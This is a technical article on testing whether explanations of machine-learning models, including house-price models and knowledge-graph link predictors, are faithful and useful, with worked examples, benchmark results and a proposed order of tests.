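The Scottish house-price studies avoid this problem if readers apply their results only to zones, because the models predict zone averages from zone averages. Someone who used the results to explain the price of a particular house would commit the fallacy.

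The best remedy is a reference at the same level as the model's predictions, such as a household survey. Such surveys are often confidential or too small to cover every neighbourhood. Area figures can still sometimes limit the possible share of households with two characteristics. If 80% of a zone's households include someone who is ill and 70% rent their homes, at least 50% must both include someone who is ill and rent. When both percentages are low, as they often are, the lower limit is zero, which is useless.

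### Association and cause

Household data would not show what causes high prices either. Suppose 50 of 100 zones are deprived. The average price is £120,000 in every deprived zone and £220,000 in every other zone, whatever the level of illness. Illness is high in 40 of the deprived zones and 10 of the others.

The average price is then £140,000 in zones with high illness and £200,000 in the rest. Illness has no effect on prices in this example, but a published correlation would show a £60,000 difference. If a model relied on illness, a faithful explanation would match a reference based on this correlation, even though a new clinic wouldn't raise house prices.

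Using several references doesn't solve this if they all leave out deprivation, because they will all show the same correlation. Better evidence comes from randomised trials, or from events that change one factor but not others, such as a hospital closing for reasons unrelated to the local economy. Few relationships in official statistics have been studied in either way, and an effect measured in one country or decade may not hold in another. A tester can also separate the triples by type of evidence, so that "is associated with" doesn't count as "causes".

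### Dates and versions

Some facts in a reference were right when someone recorded them but are now out of date. Wikidata still listed the headquarters of Roku, a streaming company, in Los Gatos years after the company moved to San Jose in 2019. A model trained on recent news could be marked wrong for giving the right city.

Question sets built from knowledge graphs go out of date in the same way. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked over 1,000 questions from 16 such sets by hand and found that only 57% of the answers were correct on average. One set still gives Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Other answers were incomplete or simply mistaken.

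Updates create another problem, because someone who repeats a test later may get a different score for the same explanation. *Improving Biomedical Knowledge Graph Quality* (Cortes, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which a decade of changes to the Gene Ontology, a reference work on what genes do, led to substantially different interpretations of the same experiments.

A tester can avoid this by downloading a fixed version, recording its date, and publishing it with the queries. The table Karamanou and colleagues published for Scotland serves this purpose because it doesn't depend on the old portal. But Cortes and colleagues found that only 9 of 16 biomedical graphs kept earlier versions available with clearly documented changes, even when they counted partial compliance as full compliance. Graphs can be very large, which makes storing every version expensive.

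The right version of the data depends on the purpose of the test. Checking whether an explanation is true of the world requires facts that were correct on the date the prediction refers to, while investigating what the model could have learned requires the data as they were when it was trained, including anything already out of date. Start and end dates on individual facts would let one download serve both purposes, and Wikidata allows editors to add them. But Nwachukwu and colleagues found that the least detailed entries on writers had almost no added details of this kind, so this solution would work worst for the people Wikidata already covers least.

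## Which further tests show whether the model or the explainer is at fault?

When an explanation doesn't match a correct, up-to-date reference, the model may have relied on something else, or the explainer may have misreported what the model relied on. To find out which, the tester needs an experiment that holds one of the two fixed. The simplest is to run the explainer on a model whose workings the tester already knows, because any error must then come from the explainer or its software.

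### Models with known workings

*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) tests explainers on models that add up separate effects, each of which depends on one or a few features. For example, at the input (1, 2, 4), the model $3x_1 + x_2x_3$ has one effect that contributes 3 and another that contributes 8. There is no single right way to divide the 8 between $x_2$ and $x_3$, so the framework compares only the sum of their attributions with 8. An explainer that returns 3, 6 and 2 for the three features therefore counts as correct, and so does one that returns 3, 100 and −92. A second score measures how closely the features in the explanation match the effects in the model, so the tester can tell when a comparison is this coarse.

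Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 models from random formulas and trained others on real data, including Boston house prices. They compared the reported contributions with the true ones using cosine distance, which is 0 if the two sets are in proportion and 2 if they are exactly opposite. For one model of Boston prices, the distance was 0.001 for SHAP, 0.709 for LIME, and 0.111 for a version of SHAP that allows for correlated features. They were surprised that this last version did worse than ordinary SHAP. But it estimates conditional values, which can credit a feature the model doesn't use, so one would expect it to do worse on a test of faithfulness.

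SHAP was also almost certain to win. In a model that adds up separate effects, interventional SHAP gives each effect its value minus its average, and the framework adds the average back before the comparison. A distance of 0.001 therefore shows that the software works, but it doesn't show that SHAP is the best explainer for other kinds of model.

The Boston data include a column calculated from the Black share of each town's population, and a neural network trained on the data used it. LIME captured only the average size of the column's effect, and another explainer, MAPLE, missed it entirely. Anyone who checked the network with MAPLE could have concluded that race played no part in its predictions. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that their framework can expose a poor explainer but can't prove that an explainer is faithful for all models.

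Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of neural networks by hand so that each network follows one simple rule exactly. In one network, a feature can cancel the effect of another, much as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative about a patient's risk. Every explainer was almost exactly right about a network that computes a plain weighted sum. On the network with cancelling features, the mean squared error was 0.055 for a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling and 0.470 for KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP. Both methods estimate the same quantity, so the gap probably comes from how accurately they estimate it.

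Their most useful finding was a software fault. In another network, some inputs add the same amount to every class's score, so they can't affect the prediction. DeepLIFT, an explainer that compares a network's response to an input with its response to a baseline, should give these inputs no credit. But the version in Captum, a popular library, had an average error of 62.9, while the other explainers had errors of 0. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied to the class probabilities instead of the scores behind them. Correcting it reduced the error to 0. With an ordinary trained network and a public dataset, the same fault would have looked like a poor match with the data, and a tester could easily have blamed the network.

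Results on hand-built networks may not carry over to trained ones. When Lee and colleagues trained networks on the same tasks, most explainers did worse, perhaps because the networks had not learned the rules exactly. But with cancelling features, DeepLIFT's error was lower on the trained network (0.061) than on the hand-built one (0.175). The hand-built network concentrates each cancellation in a few units, which switch off and block the signal that DeepLIFT follows. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over more units.

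Even when the tester knows the model's formula, the right explanation depends on what it is meant to measure. In the earlier linear price model, the percentage of detached houses has a weight of 2, but SHAP assigns that feature a value of zero in a district where the percentage is average. A tester who used the weights as the reference would mark this as a mistake, even though SHAP calculated what it is supposed to. The references in *XAI-Units* mostly measure the effect of changing a feature from zero, so a different baseline would change the right answers.

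*A True-to-the-Model Benchmark for Edge-Level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, 2025) presents a benchmark for explanations that attribute a graph neural network's predictions to individual links, as most explanations of knowledge-graph predictions do.

### Planting the answer in real data

Tests with known models often use artificial inputs. Carmichael and Scheirer drew the features for their 2,000 formulas independently, which avoids the correlations that cause much trouble in official statistics. A tester can preserve those correlations by keeping the real features and replacing only the outcome.

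In the Scottish data, for example, a tester could keep all 59 features for the 6,014 zones and rescale the features to a common scale. The tester would then give each zone an artificial price equal to twice its share of detached dwellings minus its illness factor, plus some noise. After training the usual kind of model on these prices, the tester would run the explainer on both the formula and the trained model.

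| Explanation of the formula | Explanation of the trained model | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | no fault found |
| right | wrong | the model learned something else, or is harder to explain |
| wrong | right or wrong | the explainer does not work on these features |

For the middle row, the tester can also raise the illness factor slightly in each zone, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the predictions fall as much as the formula requires. If they fall by only half as much, and also fall when employment deprivation rises, the model relies partly on each feature. An explanation that credits both is then correct, and the mismatch comes from the model.

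The main weakness of testing with an invented house-price formula is that nobody knows the real one, and an explainer that is accurate on the invented formula may not be accurate on the real one. Using several formulas would help. Some should include interactions between features, and for GraphSAGE some should depend on neighbouring zones.

In chemistry, some outcomes follow from a molecule's structure by definition. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) labels 50,000 real molecules from the public database ChEMBL for seven tasks, such as whether a molecule contains boron or a particular double ring, or has more than four rings. Software can find these structures, so the reference marks exactly the atoms and bonds that justify a positive label.

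The best network had F1 scores from 93% to almost 100% on the seven tasks. But GNNExplainer's average area under the ROC curve for identifying which atoms mattered was 0.54, barely better than guessing. The best explainer, which uses the network's gradients, reached 0.84.

Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may be the network's fault, because they can't guarantee that it uses the intended structure. A network that detects boron compounds with an F1 of 99.96% is almost certainly using the boron atom. Shortcuts are more plausible when the network looks for a long list of structures that cause false alarms in drug screening, where its F1 was 93%. Some references also mark more atoms than the network needs. In a molecule with six rings, any five are enough to show that there are more than four, but the reference marks the atoms of all six.

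The benchmark also covers molecules that lack the structure. No atom should stand out in these, so an explanation passes if none of its values is a statistical outlier. But a program that gave every atom a random value between 0 and 1 would almost never produce an outlier by the benchmark's rule, so it would score close to 1 on these molecules. It would score 0.5 on the others, for an average of about 0.75, which is higher than the 0.67 averaged by the best explainer of atoms in the study. The scores on molecules that contain the structure are therefore much better evidence than the averages.

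### A reference taken from the model's own responses

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published a framework that avoids the problem of a model that learned the wrong thing. They remove a component, record how much the model's prediction changes, and use that change as the reference. Their image and time-series data come from artificial birds whose combination of parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail, determines their species. The time series trace the distance from the bird's centre to its outline. The reference remains usable even if the model is poor, as it was for the time series, with an F1 of 0.63.

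They tested nine explainers. The similarity score below measures the overlap between the reported and reference importance, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Data | Best explainer | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird silhouettes | 0.38 (DeepLIFT and integrated gradients) | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Time series | 0.52 (RISE) | 0.007 | 0.44 |
| Tables | 0.98 (gradient) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

No explainer did well on all three kinds of data. The near-perfect result on tables is less impressive than it looks, because the winning method measures nearly the same thing as the reference. The method uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the prediction changes for an infinitely small step in a feature. The reference is the change in the prediction when the feature falls by one step of 0.01.

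SHAP measures something else, so even an exact SHAP calculation could lose marks. The label in the table data is "yes" when a weighted sum of three transformed features exceeds 0.6, and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If all three features are at their maximum of 1 and the baseline is zero, the first feature gets a Shapley value of 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each. Small steps would instead divide the credit in proportion to the weights, as 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, if the network follows the weighted sum smoothly. The overlap between the two is 0.88. Both calculations are correct, but the benchmark would count the difference as an error by SHAP.

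### Removing the facts that the explanation names

A tester can apply the same idea to a real model by removing the facts an explanation cites and running the model again. If the prediction hardly changes, the model probably didn't depend on those facts. The deletion test for DBR-X worked this way.

A test that alters the input can mislead, because the altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Suppose every person in a family graph has two recorded parents, and the tester deletes one. The model was never trained on a person with only one recorded parent, so its prediction may change because the input is unfamiliar, even if the missing parent was irrelevant.

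Miró-Nicolau and colleagues dealt with this by including birds with missing parts in the training data. For the tables, they used about four million training examples with three features that could each take 101 values. That gives only about a million possible inputs, so hardly any altered input would be new to the network. But these remedies require the tester to train the model, and a model trained on incomplete examples may behave differently from the one people use.

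For an existing model, the tester can instead compare the effect of deleting the facts named in the explanation with that of deleting random facts of the same number and kind. If deleting a random parent changes the prediction as much as deleting the named one, the change is weak evidence about the explanation. If deleting the named parent has a much larger effect, the strangeness of the altered input is probably not the only reason.

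Retraining is the other way around the problem. The tester removes the facts from the training data and trains a new model, which then has no reason to find their absence strange. Sun, Shi and Tong (2024), in *eXpath*, evaluate explanations of knowledge-graph predictions like this. They select facts that the model predicts well, delete the facts that the explainer gave as reasons, retrain, and calculate

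$$\delta\text{MRR} = 1 - \frac{\text{MRR}_{\text{new}}}{\text{MRR}_{\text{original}}}$$

MRR is the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answers. Suppose three correct answers rank 1st, 1st and 2nd before retraining and 4th, 1st and 10th after it. The MRR falls from 0.83 to 0.45, so δMRR, the relative drop, is 0.46.

Sun and colleagues' explainer, eXpath, favours facts that lie on chains between the two entities and fit rules that often hold in the graph. They report that adding it improved explanations by about 20% on two main measures compared with the best existing method. This is encouraging for testers who use linked data, because it suggests that facts chosen partly for their meaning can also be ones the model depends on.

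Retraining the model for every explanation is slow. Kelpie, an earlier explainer, estimates the effect of removing a fact by creating a stand-in for the entity and training only the stand-in on the altered facts. Sun and colleagues retrain the whole model but delete the facts for many predictions at once. A deletion meant for one prediction could then affect another, though they expect this to be rare if the predictions involve different entities.

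The larger problem is that retraining produces a different model. If the original predicted a marriage from the reversed triple, the new one might learn to predict it from the couple's shared children and rank it just as high. A δMRR of zero would then show only that the triple was replaceable. Training also varies from run to run, so the tester should retrain several times and compare the results with those from removing random facts.

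### Tests of faithfulness that disagree

Deleting the named facts is one of several tests of faithfulness, and these tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega show this for three common tests in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (November 2026).

In one example, a model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importance values to the features. The first test compares each explanation's values with the four drops and averages the squared errors. The second keeps only the two highest-ranked features and measures how much the score falls. The third removes those two features and again measures the fall.

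| Explanation | Squared error (lower is better) | Loss when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Loss without the top two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first gives the exact effect of removing each feature, but its top two features score only 1 out of 20 on their own. Adding the third feature raises the score to 19, so the features evidently work in combination. If their effects were additive, the second and third tests would always agree.

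Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single test is the correct one in general. An explanation that lists two features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, which are different claims about the model. They advise choosing the test that fits the explanation's use and reporting the choice with reasons.

They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit, which state the main reasons for the refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit applications by 2.5. The Shapley value divides the 4 equally, so the first two factors get 2 each and a notice with two reasons omits both. But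 correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can miss factors that matter. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, changing just one leaves the penalty in place, so both appear to have no effect. The same can happen with linked facts. If a drug graph contains two mechanisms that are each enough for the prediction, each will pass a test that keeps only that mechanism but fail a test that deletes it. Testers should use deletion to establish whether the model needed the recorded mechanism, and keep only the mechanism to establish whether it was enough. They should choose the test before seeing the scores, since with three tests available it is easy to find one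 that favours a preferred explainer.

### Shuffled outcomes and random models

An explainer may also produce the expected answer regardless of what the model has learned. Two randomisation tests can detect this. In the first, the tester shuffles the outcomes, so that each zone gets another zone's house price, then trains a new model and explains it. In the second, the tester keeps the data but replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. If the explainer still gives the expected answer, the original match probably had little to do with what the model learned.

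The two versions detect different faults. Suppose an explainer ignores the model and lists the features most strongly correlated with the recorded prices. Its list changes when the prices are shuffled, so it seems to respond properly, but the list stays the same when the model is randomised, which shows that the explainer ignores the model. The program that reverses a marriage triple would return the same answer after either change.

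Randomising the network would be a useful check on explainers that favour plausible mechanisms. If DBR-X still gave high mask values to benazepril's links through ACE after this randomisation, its tendency to favour chains from drug to disease would account for much of its agreement with DrugMechDB.

The explainer isn't always at fault when an explanation still matches the reference after the model's weights are randomized. A graph neural network with random weights still passes messages only between nearby nodes, so if the reference contains the nearest links, a faithful explanation of the random network may include some of them. An explanation that changes with the model can still be unfaithful, because an explainer that ranked the features in exactly the wrong order would also give a different answer for a different model.

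A less drastic change to the model can be easier to interpret. The tester could train the price model without the illness factor and then run the explainer on all 59 features. The new model can't use the illness factor, so the explainer should give that factor an attribution of zero. Interventional SHAP would pass this test, but conditional SHAP probably wouldn't.

### How many matches to expect by chance

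Some agreement with the data will occur by luck. Suppose a reference lists 10 of the 59 Scottish features as relevant, and an explainer names five features. If it picked them at random, the expected number of matches would be 5 × 10/59, or about 0.85. The probability of exactly *k* matches is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{49}{5-k}}{\binom{59}{5}}$$

This gives 38% for no matches, 42% for one, 17% for two, and 3% for three or more. One or two matches could therefore easily be chance, while three or more would be fairly surprising for a single explainer. But if a tester tried 20 explainers or settings that all picked independently at random, the chance that at least one would get three or more matches is 46%.

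The calculation assumes that every set of five features is equally likely. This is false when features are correlated, because an explainer that selects one fire statistic is likely to select others. For example, 60 features might fall into 12 groups of five near-duplicates, with two whole groups on the reference list. An explainer that selects all five features from one random group has an expected score of 0.83, almost the same as before. But all five match the list one time in six, so the chance of three or more matches is 17% instead of 3%.

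Shuffling the outcomes gives a better baseline, because it keeps the correlations between features. The tester shuffles the prices 99 times, trains and explains a model each time, and counts the matches. If the real explanation has more matches than all 99 others, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 100. Shuffling also accounts for any bias the explainer has towards certain features, such as those with many distinct values.

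Shuffled prices are still too easy a baseline because shuffling removes their spatial pattern. Real prices are similar in neighbouring zones, and so are many of the features, so a feature can appear related to price by chance. A stricter baseline would use invented prices that vary as smoothly across the map as real ones. Some models also learn nothing from shuffled data and predict the average everywhere, so the explainer has nothing to rank.

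### An order for the tests

In the steps below, the checks on the explainer and the model come before the comparison with the data, because a tester who starts with the comparison won't know how to interpret a mismatch. Each claim depends on the explanation passing that step, and applies only to the model, data and explainer tested.

| Step | What the tester does | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
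| 1 | Publish the reference, the scoring rule and the chosen test of faithfulness before running the explainer | The tester did not choose the standard to suit the result |
| 2 | Explain a known formula applied to the real features | The explainer and its software can give correct answers on these data |
| 3 | Plant a known outcome, train the usual kind of model, and explain it | The model and explainer together can recover a relationship like the planted one |
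| 4 | Test the real model on areas or entities held out of training, with known shortcuts such as reversed triples removed | The model learned something that holds beyond its training data |
| 5 | Explain the real model and compare the number of matches with shuffled or invented outcomes | The explanation agrees with the data more than luck would produce |
| 6 | Randomise the model, or retrain it without a listed feature | The agreement depends on what the model learned |
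| 7 | Delete the matching facts, and compare the effect with deleting similar random facts | This model's prediction depends on those facts |
| 8 | Retrain several times without the matching facts | Models of this kind need those facts to make the prediction as well |

A failure at step 2 points to the explainer, and a failure at step 4 points to the model. If step 3 fails after step 2 passes, the tester should change the planted features one at a time to see what the model learned. A mismatch at step 5 is more likely to come from the model if the explainer passed steps 2 and 3. The tester can check by deleting the facts the explainer named in place of those in the reference. If the prediction collapses, the explainer has probably found something the model relies on that the reference doesn't list.

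## Do explanations that match the data help people?

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still not help the person who reads it. A common measure of help is forward simulatability, which is how much better someone can predict a model's output with the explanation than without it. *LP-DIXIT* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025) applies this measure to link prediction. Because domain experts are hard to find, it uses a language model in their place to predict the output.

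### How LP-DIXIT scores an explanation

The language model, called the verifier, gets a triple with the object missing, such as "Princess Marie Anne has grandparent ...". It guesses the object once without the explanation and once with it. If *LP(q)* is the link predictor's answer to question *q*, and *S(q, x)* is the verifier's guess given explanation *x*, the score is

$$F(q,x) = \mathbb{1}[S(q,x)=LP(q)] - \mathbb{1}[S(q,\varnothing)=LP(q)]$$

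Each term is 1 if the guess matches the predictor's answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the score can only be 1, 0 or −1. The guesses in these examples are invented:

| Predictor's answer | Explanation | Guess without it | Guess with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Anne has grandparent Anne of Austria | Marie Anne has parent Louis XIV, who has parent Anne | Louis XIII | Anne of Austria | 1 |
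| Maria Mozart has parent Leopold | Maria's brother Wolfgang has parent Leopold | Leopold | Leopold | 0 |
| Milan is located in Italy | Milan is a city in France | Italy | France | −1 |

Louis XIII was Marie Anne's grandfather, but the guess counts as wrong because the predictor gave a different answer. An explanation also scores 0 if both guesses are wrong. An average of 0 could come from an explainer that never makes a difference or from one that helps and misleads equally often, so it is better to report how often each score occurs.

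Barile and colleagues' library *GRAINSACK* automates the whole procedure. It trains the link predictor, selects its top-ranked predictions, runs each explainer and puts the explanations into a prompt. The tester can add solved examples, or a list of permitted answers to keep the verifier's answers within the graph.

### Agreement with human ratings

LP-DIXIT can replace human evaluators only if its scores match their judgements. Barile and colleagues report an overall agreement with user evaluations. The library can also calculate precision and recall separately for the scores 1, 0 and −1, but the article presenting it gives no results.

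Separate figures would be useful because the human labels don't correspond closely to the scores. For the French royal-family dataset, Barile and colleagues sorted the human ratings of intuitiveness into three groups and labelled the lowest group −1. In LP-DIXIT, −1 means that an explanation led to a wrong answer, but people can find an explanation unintuitive without being misled by it. The boundaries between the groups also depend on rank, so some explanations would get −1 even if people found all of them intuitive.

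The library labels every explanation in the artificial FRUNI and FTREE datasets as valuable, so a program that scored them all 1 would presumably agree perfectly with those labels. In October 2025, d'Amato still listed a dedicated study comparing LP-DIXIT with users as future work.

### Explanations that name the answer

*LPX-AbPoint* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, July 2026) used LP-DIXIT to compare six explainers on four knowledge graphs and three link predictors. The comparison covered 100 correct predictions for each pairing of graph and predictor. The verifier, Llama 3.1 70B, chose from the predictor's top 20 answers. The table gives averages over the four graphs for ComplEx, one of the three predictors.

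| Explainer | What it returns | Explanations that scored 1 | Names the answer in the two published examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPX-AnyBURL | a rule learned from the graph, with supporting facts | 62% | yes |
| LPX-AbPoint | ontology rules, with real or hypothetical facts | 52% | yes |
| Criage | one fact that shares the predicted object | 48% | yes |
| Kelpie++ | one or two facts about the subject | 23% | no |
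| DP | one fact about the subject | 15% | no |
| IMAGINE | hypothetical facts about the subject | 11% | no |

At most 17% of explanations scored −1 for any combination of explainer, graph and predictor. Barile and colleagues conclude that explainers that add rules or hypotheses to the existing facts consistently do better than those that use only existing facts. This is a little too strong, because Criage, which uses only existing facts, beat LPX-AbPoint in three of their eight comparisons.

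The last column suggests another reason for the ranking. One published example is the prediction that Nyenrode University is an organization. Criage's explanation was that a different university, AGH, is an organization, while DP's gave the town where Nyenrode is located. A verifier that has to choose from 20 answers can pick the one that appears in Criage's explanation. In both examples, the three highest-scoring explainers included the answer in their explanations and the other three didn't.

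A legitimate explanation sometimes has to name the answer. LPX-AbPoint explained the same prediction with the rule that every school is an organization, which can't be stated without the word "organization". But the comparison needs a control, and *GRAINSACK* already includes a suitable one, an explainer that picks random facts involving the predicted object. If this random explainer scored nearly as well as Criage, most of Criage's score would come from revealing the answer.

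This may also affect Barile and colleagues' 2025 conclusion that the most effective explanations consist of a single fact. In the 2026 results, Criage's single facts beat Kelpie++'s explanations, but DP's single facts, which concern the subject, did worse than Kelpie++'s explanations on average for all three predictors. The choice of facts therefore seems to matter more than the number of facts.

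Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, demonstrated the problem for text classifiers. They replaced class names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", so that the verifier had to work out what each class was. They then added a dummy explainer that only gave the name of the predicted class. It beat every real method they tested, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, prevents this by showing the verifier explanations only of cases other than the one it has to predict, so that it has to generalise from them.

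### Answers the verifier already has

The verifier may also answer correctly without the explanation. A language model that has learned the French royal family's genealogy from its training text can name Anne of Austria unaided, so even an excellent explanation scores 0. If the verifier answers a share *p* of the questions correctly without help, no explainer can average more than 1 − *p*, which is 0.2 when *p* is 0.8.

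The 2026 results place some limits on *p*. Explanations scored 1 only on questions the verifier had got wrong without help, and −1 only on questions it had got right. On the graph YAGO4-20 with the predictor ConvE, the highest share of 1s was 60% and the highest share of −1s was 17%, so the verifier must have got between 17% and 40% right without help. On YAGO3-10 with the same predictor, 97% of LPX-AnyBURL's explanations scored 1, so the verifier got at most 3% right without help, and its prior knowledge can't have hidden many good explanations. A tester could remove most of the problem by separately reporting how often each explainer helped on questions the verifier had got wrong.

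The verifier can also succeed without predicting the model's answer. LP-DIXIT prompts it for the object that makes the triple true and doesn't mention the link predictor. Since the 2026 comparison used only correct predictions, the true answer and the predictor's answer were always the same. A high score therefore shows that an explanation led the verifier to the true answer, and the explanation would do that equally well if the predictor had relied on something else.

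Including wrong predictions in a test can help distinguish a verifier that predicts the classifier's output from one that just gives the true class. Poché and colleagues balanced their test so that half of the classifier's predictions were wrong, so a verifier that always gave the true class would match only 50% of them. Given only a task description and the class names, the verifier still matched over 70% on several datasets. It must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes on those datasets, presumably because the same texts were hard for both to classify.

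Adding explanations improved scores only slightly for three of the four language models tested and lowered them for the fourth. The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference. In one task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method listed dental terms as evidence for "dentist", while another listed academic terms as evidence against it, and both scored 0.712. Telling the verifier to imitate the classifier generally lowered its scores. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions.

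Poché and colleagues don't claim that the verifiers ignored the explanations, and there is a reasonable case for using automated verifiers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier evidence that verifiers' scores correlate positively with people's judgements of how useful explanations are. It trains its verifier to imitate the model and uses only explanations that point to parts of the input, since free text could give away the answer. LP-DIXIT doesn't train its verifier to imitate the model or limit explanations in this way, so that evidence supports it only weakly.

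### An experiment with people

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether more correct explanations help people understand a model. Their 200 participants looked at curves and predicted whether a simulated AI would classify each one as A or B. The AI chose A if a certain stretch of the curve had a peak and B if it had a valley. The stretch was in a different place on each curve, and the rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size. Participants therefore needed the explanation, a highlighted region, to know where to look.

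The four groups differed only in how much of the highlighting covered the right stretch. Each participant had 20 practice curves with feedback and then 20 test curves without it.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy on the test | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

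Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Lowering the overlap from 100% to 70% led participants to make about three more mistakes in 20, but lowering it further to 55% made little difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The true difference could be anywhere from zero to nearly 15 percentage points, so the result gives little help in choosing between two fairly good explainers.

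Correct explanations were also far from enough. With perfect highlighting, 23 of the 51 participants reached 80% accuracy, and only 12 of those 23 could state the rule. Some participants across the groups described only the highlighting, not the curve under it.

The experiment shows that large errors in an explanation can matter to people, but not whether it helps them more when an explanation matches the model or when it matches the data. The AI's rule was also the true rule for the classes, so an explanation that matched the model also matched the data. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the two separately in future work. Every group had an explanation, so the results don't show whether poor highlighting misled people or was just useless. A highlighted curve is very different from a list of triples, so the 70% figure shouldn't be used as a threshold for knowledge graphs.

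### Why preference is weak evidence

Asking people whether an explanation is good is much easier than testing what they can do with it, but across all the groups in the same experiment, ratings were only weakly correlated with accuracy. Among participants shown highlighting with 70% overlap, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% of those shown 55% overlap, although both groups did little better than guessing. With perfect highlighting, 59% agreed.

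Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) report an "optimal ratio" of 83.3% in a human evaluation of *KGExplainer*, apparently the share of answers in which people preferred their explainer. KGExplainer returns a connected group of facts instead of a single fact or path. A path might explain why Alibaba and JD.com are competitors by showing that both invest in retail. Ma and colleagues point out that this isn't conclusive, since the companies might operate in different places, and add the fact that both are located in China.

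Most readers would probably find the second explanation more convincing. But they can judge only whether the facts support the conclusion, because they can't see what the link predictor relied on. If the predictor ignored location, adding location to the explanation would make it more convincing but less faithful.

KGExplainer chooses facts partly by their effect on the model. It removes each nearby entity, retrains the predictor on the surrounding part of the graph, and keeps the entities whose removal changes the prediction most. A survey of readers can't show whether this procedure produces faithful explanations. To check whether the selected facts are enough for the prediction, Ma and colleagues train a second model to imitate the predictor and give it only those facts. This is better evidence than the survey, but it applies to the original predictor only as far as the second model imitates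 it accurately.

### Usefulness and harm

People usually want an explanation to help them do something, such as decide whether to fund research on a drug. A complete and faithful list of thousands of weights would be no use to them. It therefore seems right to judge explanations partly by whether they help, and to prefer a short account people can use over a slightly more faithful one they can't.

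A convincing explanation can lead people to trust a model when they shouldn't. Balbi and colleagues note that high persuasiveness can be good or bad depending on the context. Baer and colleagues review experiments that include some direct evidence of harm. In one, incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially non-experts. In another, on architectural styles, they also made people worse at the task after the AI's help had ended. Those explanations were wrong about the pictures, but an explanation that is true of the world and unfaithful to the model would be harder to notice.

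For example, a model might predict that benazepril treats high blood pressure only because chemically similar drugs do, while the explainer gives the textbook mechanism, that it inhibits ACE. The explanation would help a reader guess this prediction. But the reader would also expect the model to reject a chemically similar drug that has no effect on ACE, and the model might well accept it.

Testers can therefore reconcile usefulness and faithfulness more easily if they measure how well people can predict a model's answers in other cases. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) measured this for language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The study found that explanations often gave readers wrong expectations about the model's other answers, and that more plausible explanations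 were no less likely to do so.

Linked data would make such a test fairly easy to build. A tester could show people the explanation for benazepril, then ask what the model would predict if the graph lacked the drug's link to ACE, and what it would predict if the graph lacked the similar drugs. People who read a faithful explanation should answer both questions more accurately than people who read the textbook mechanism.
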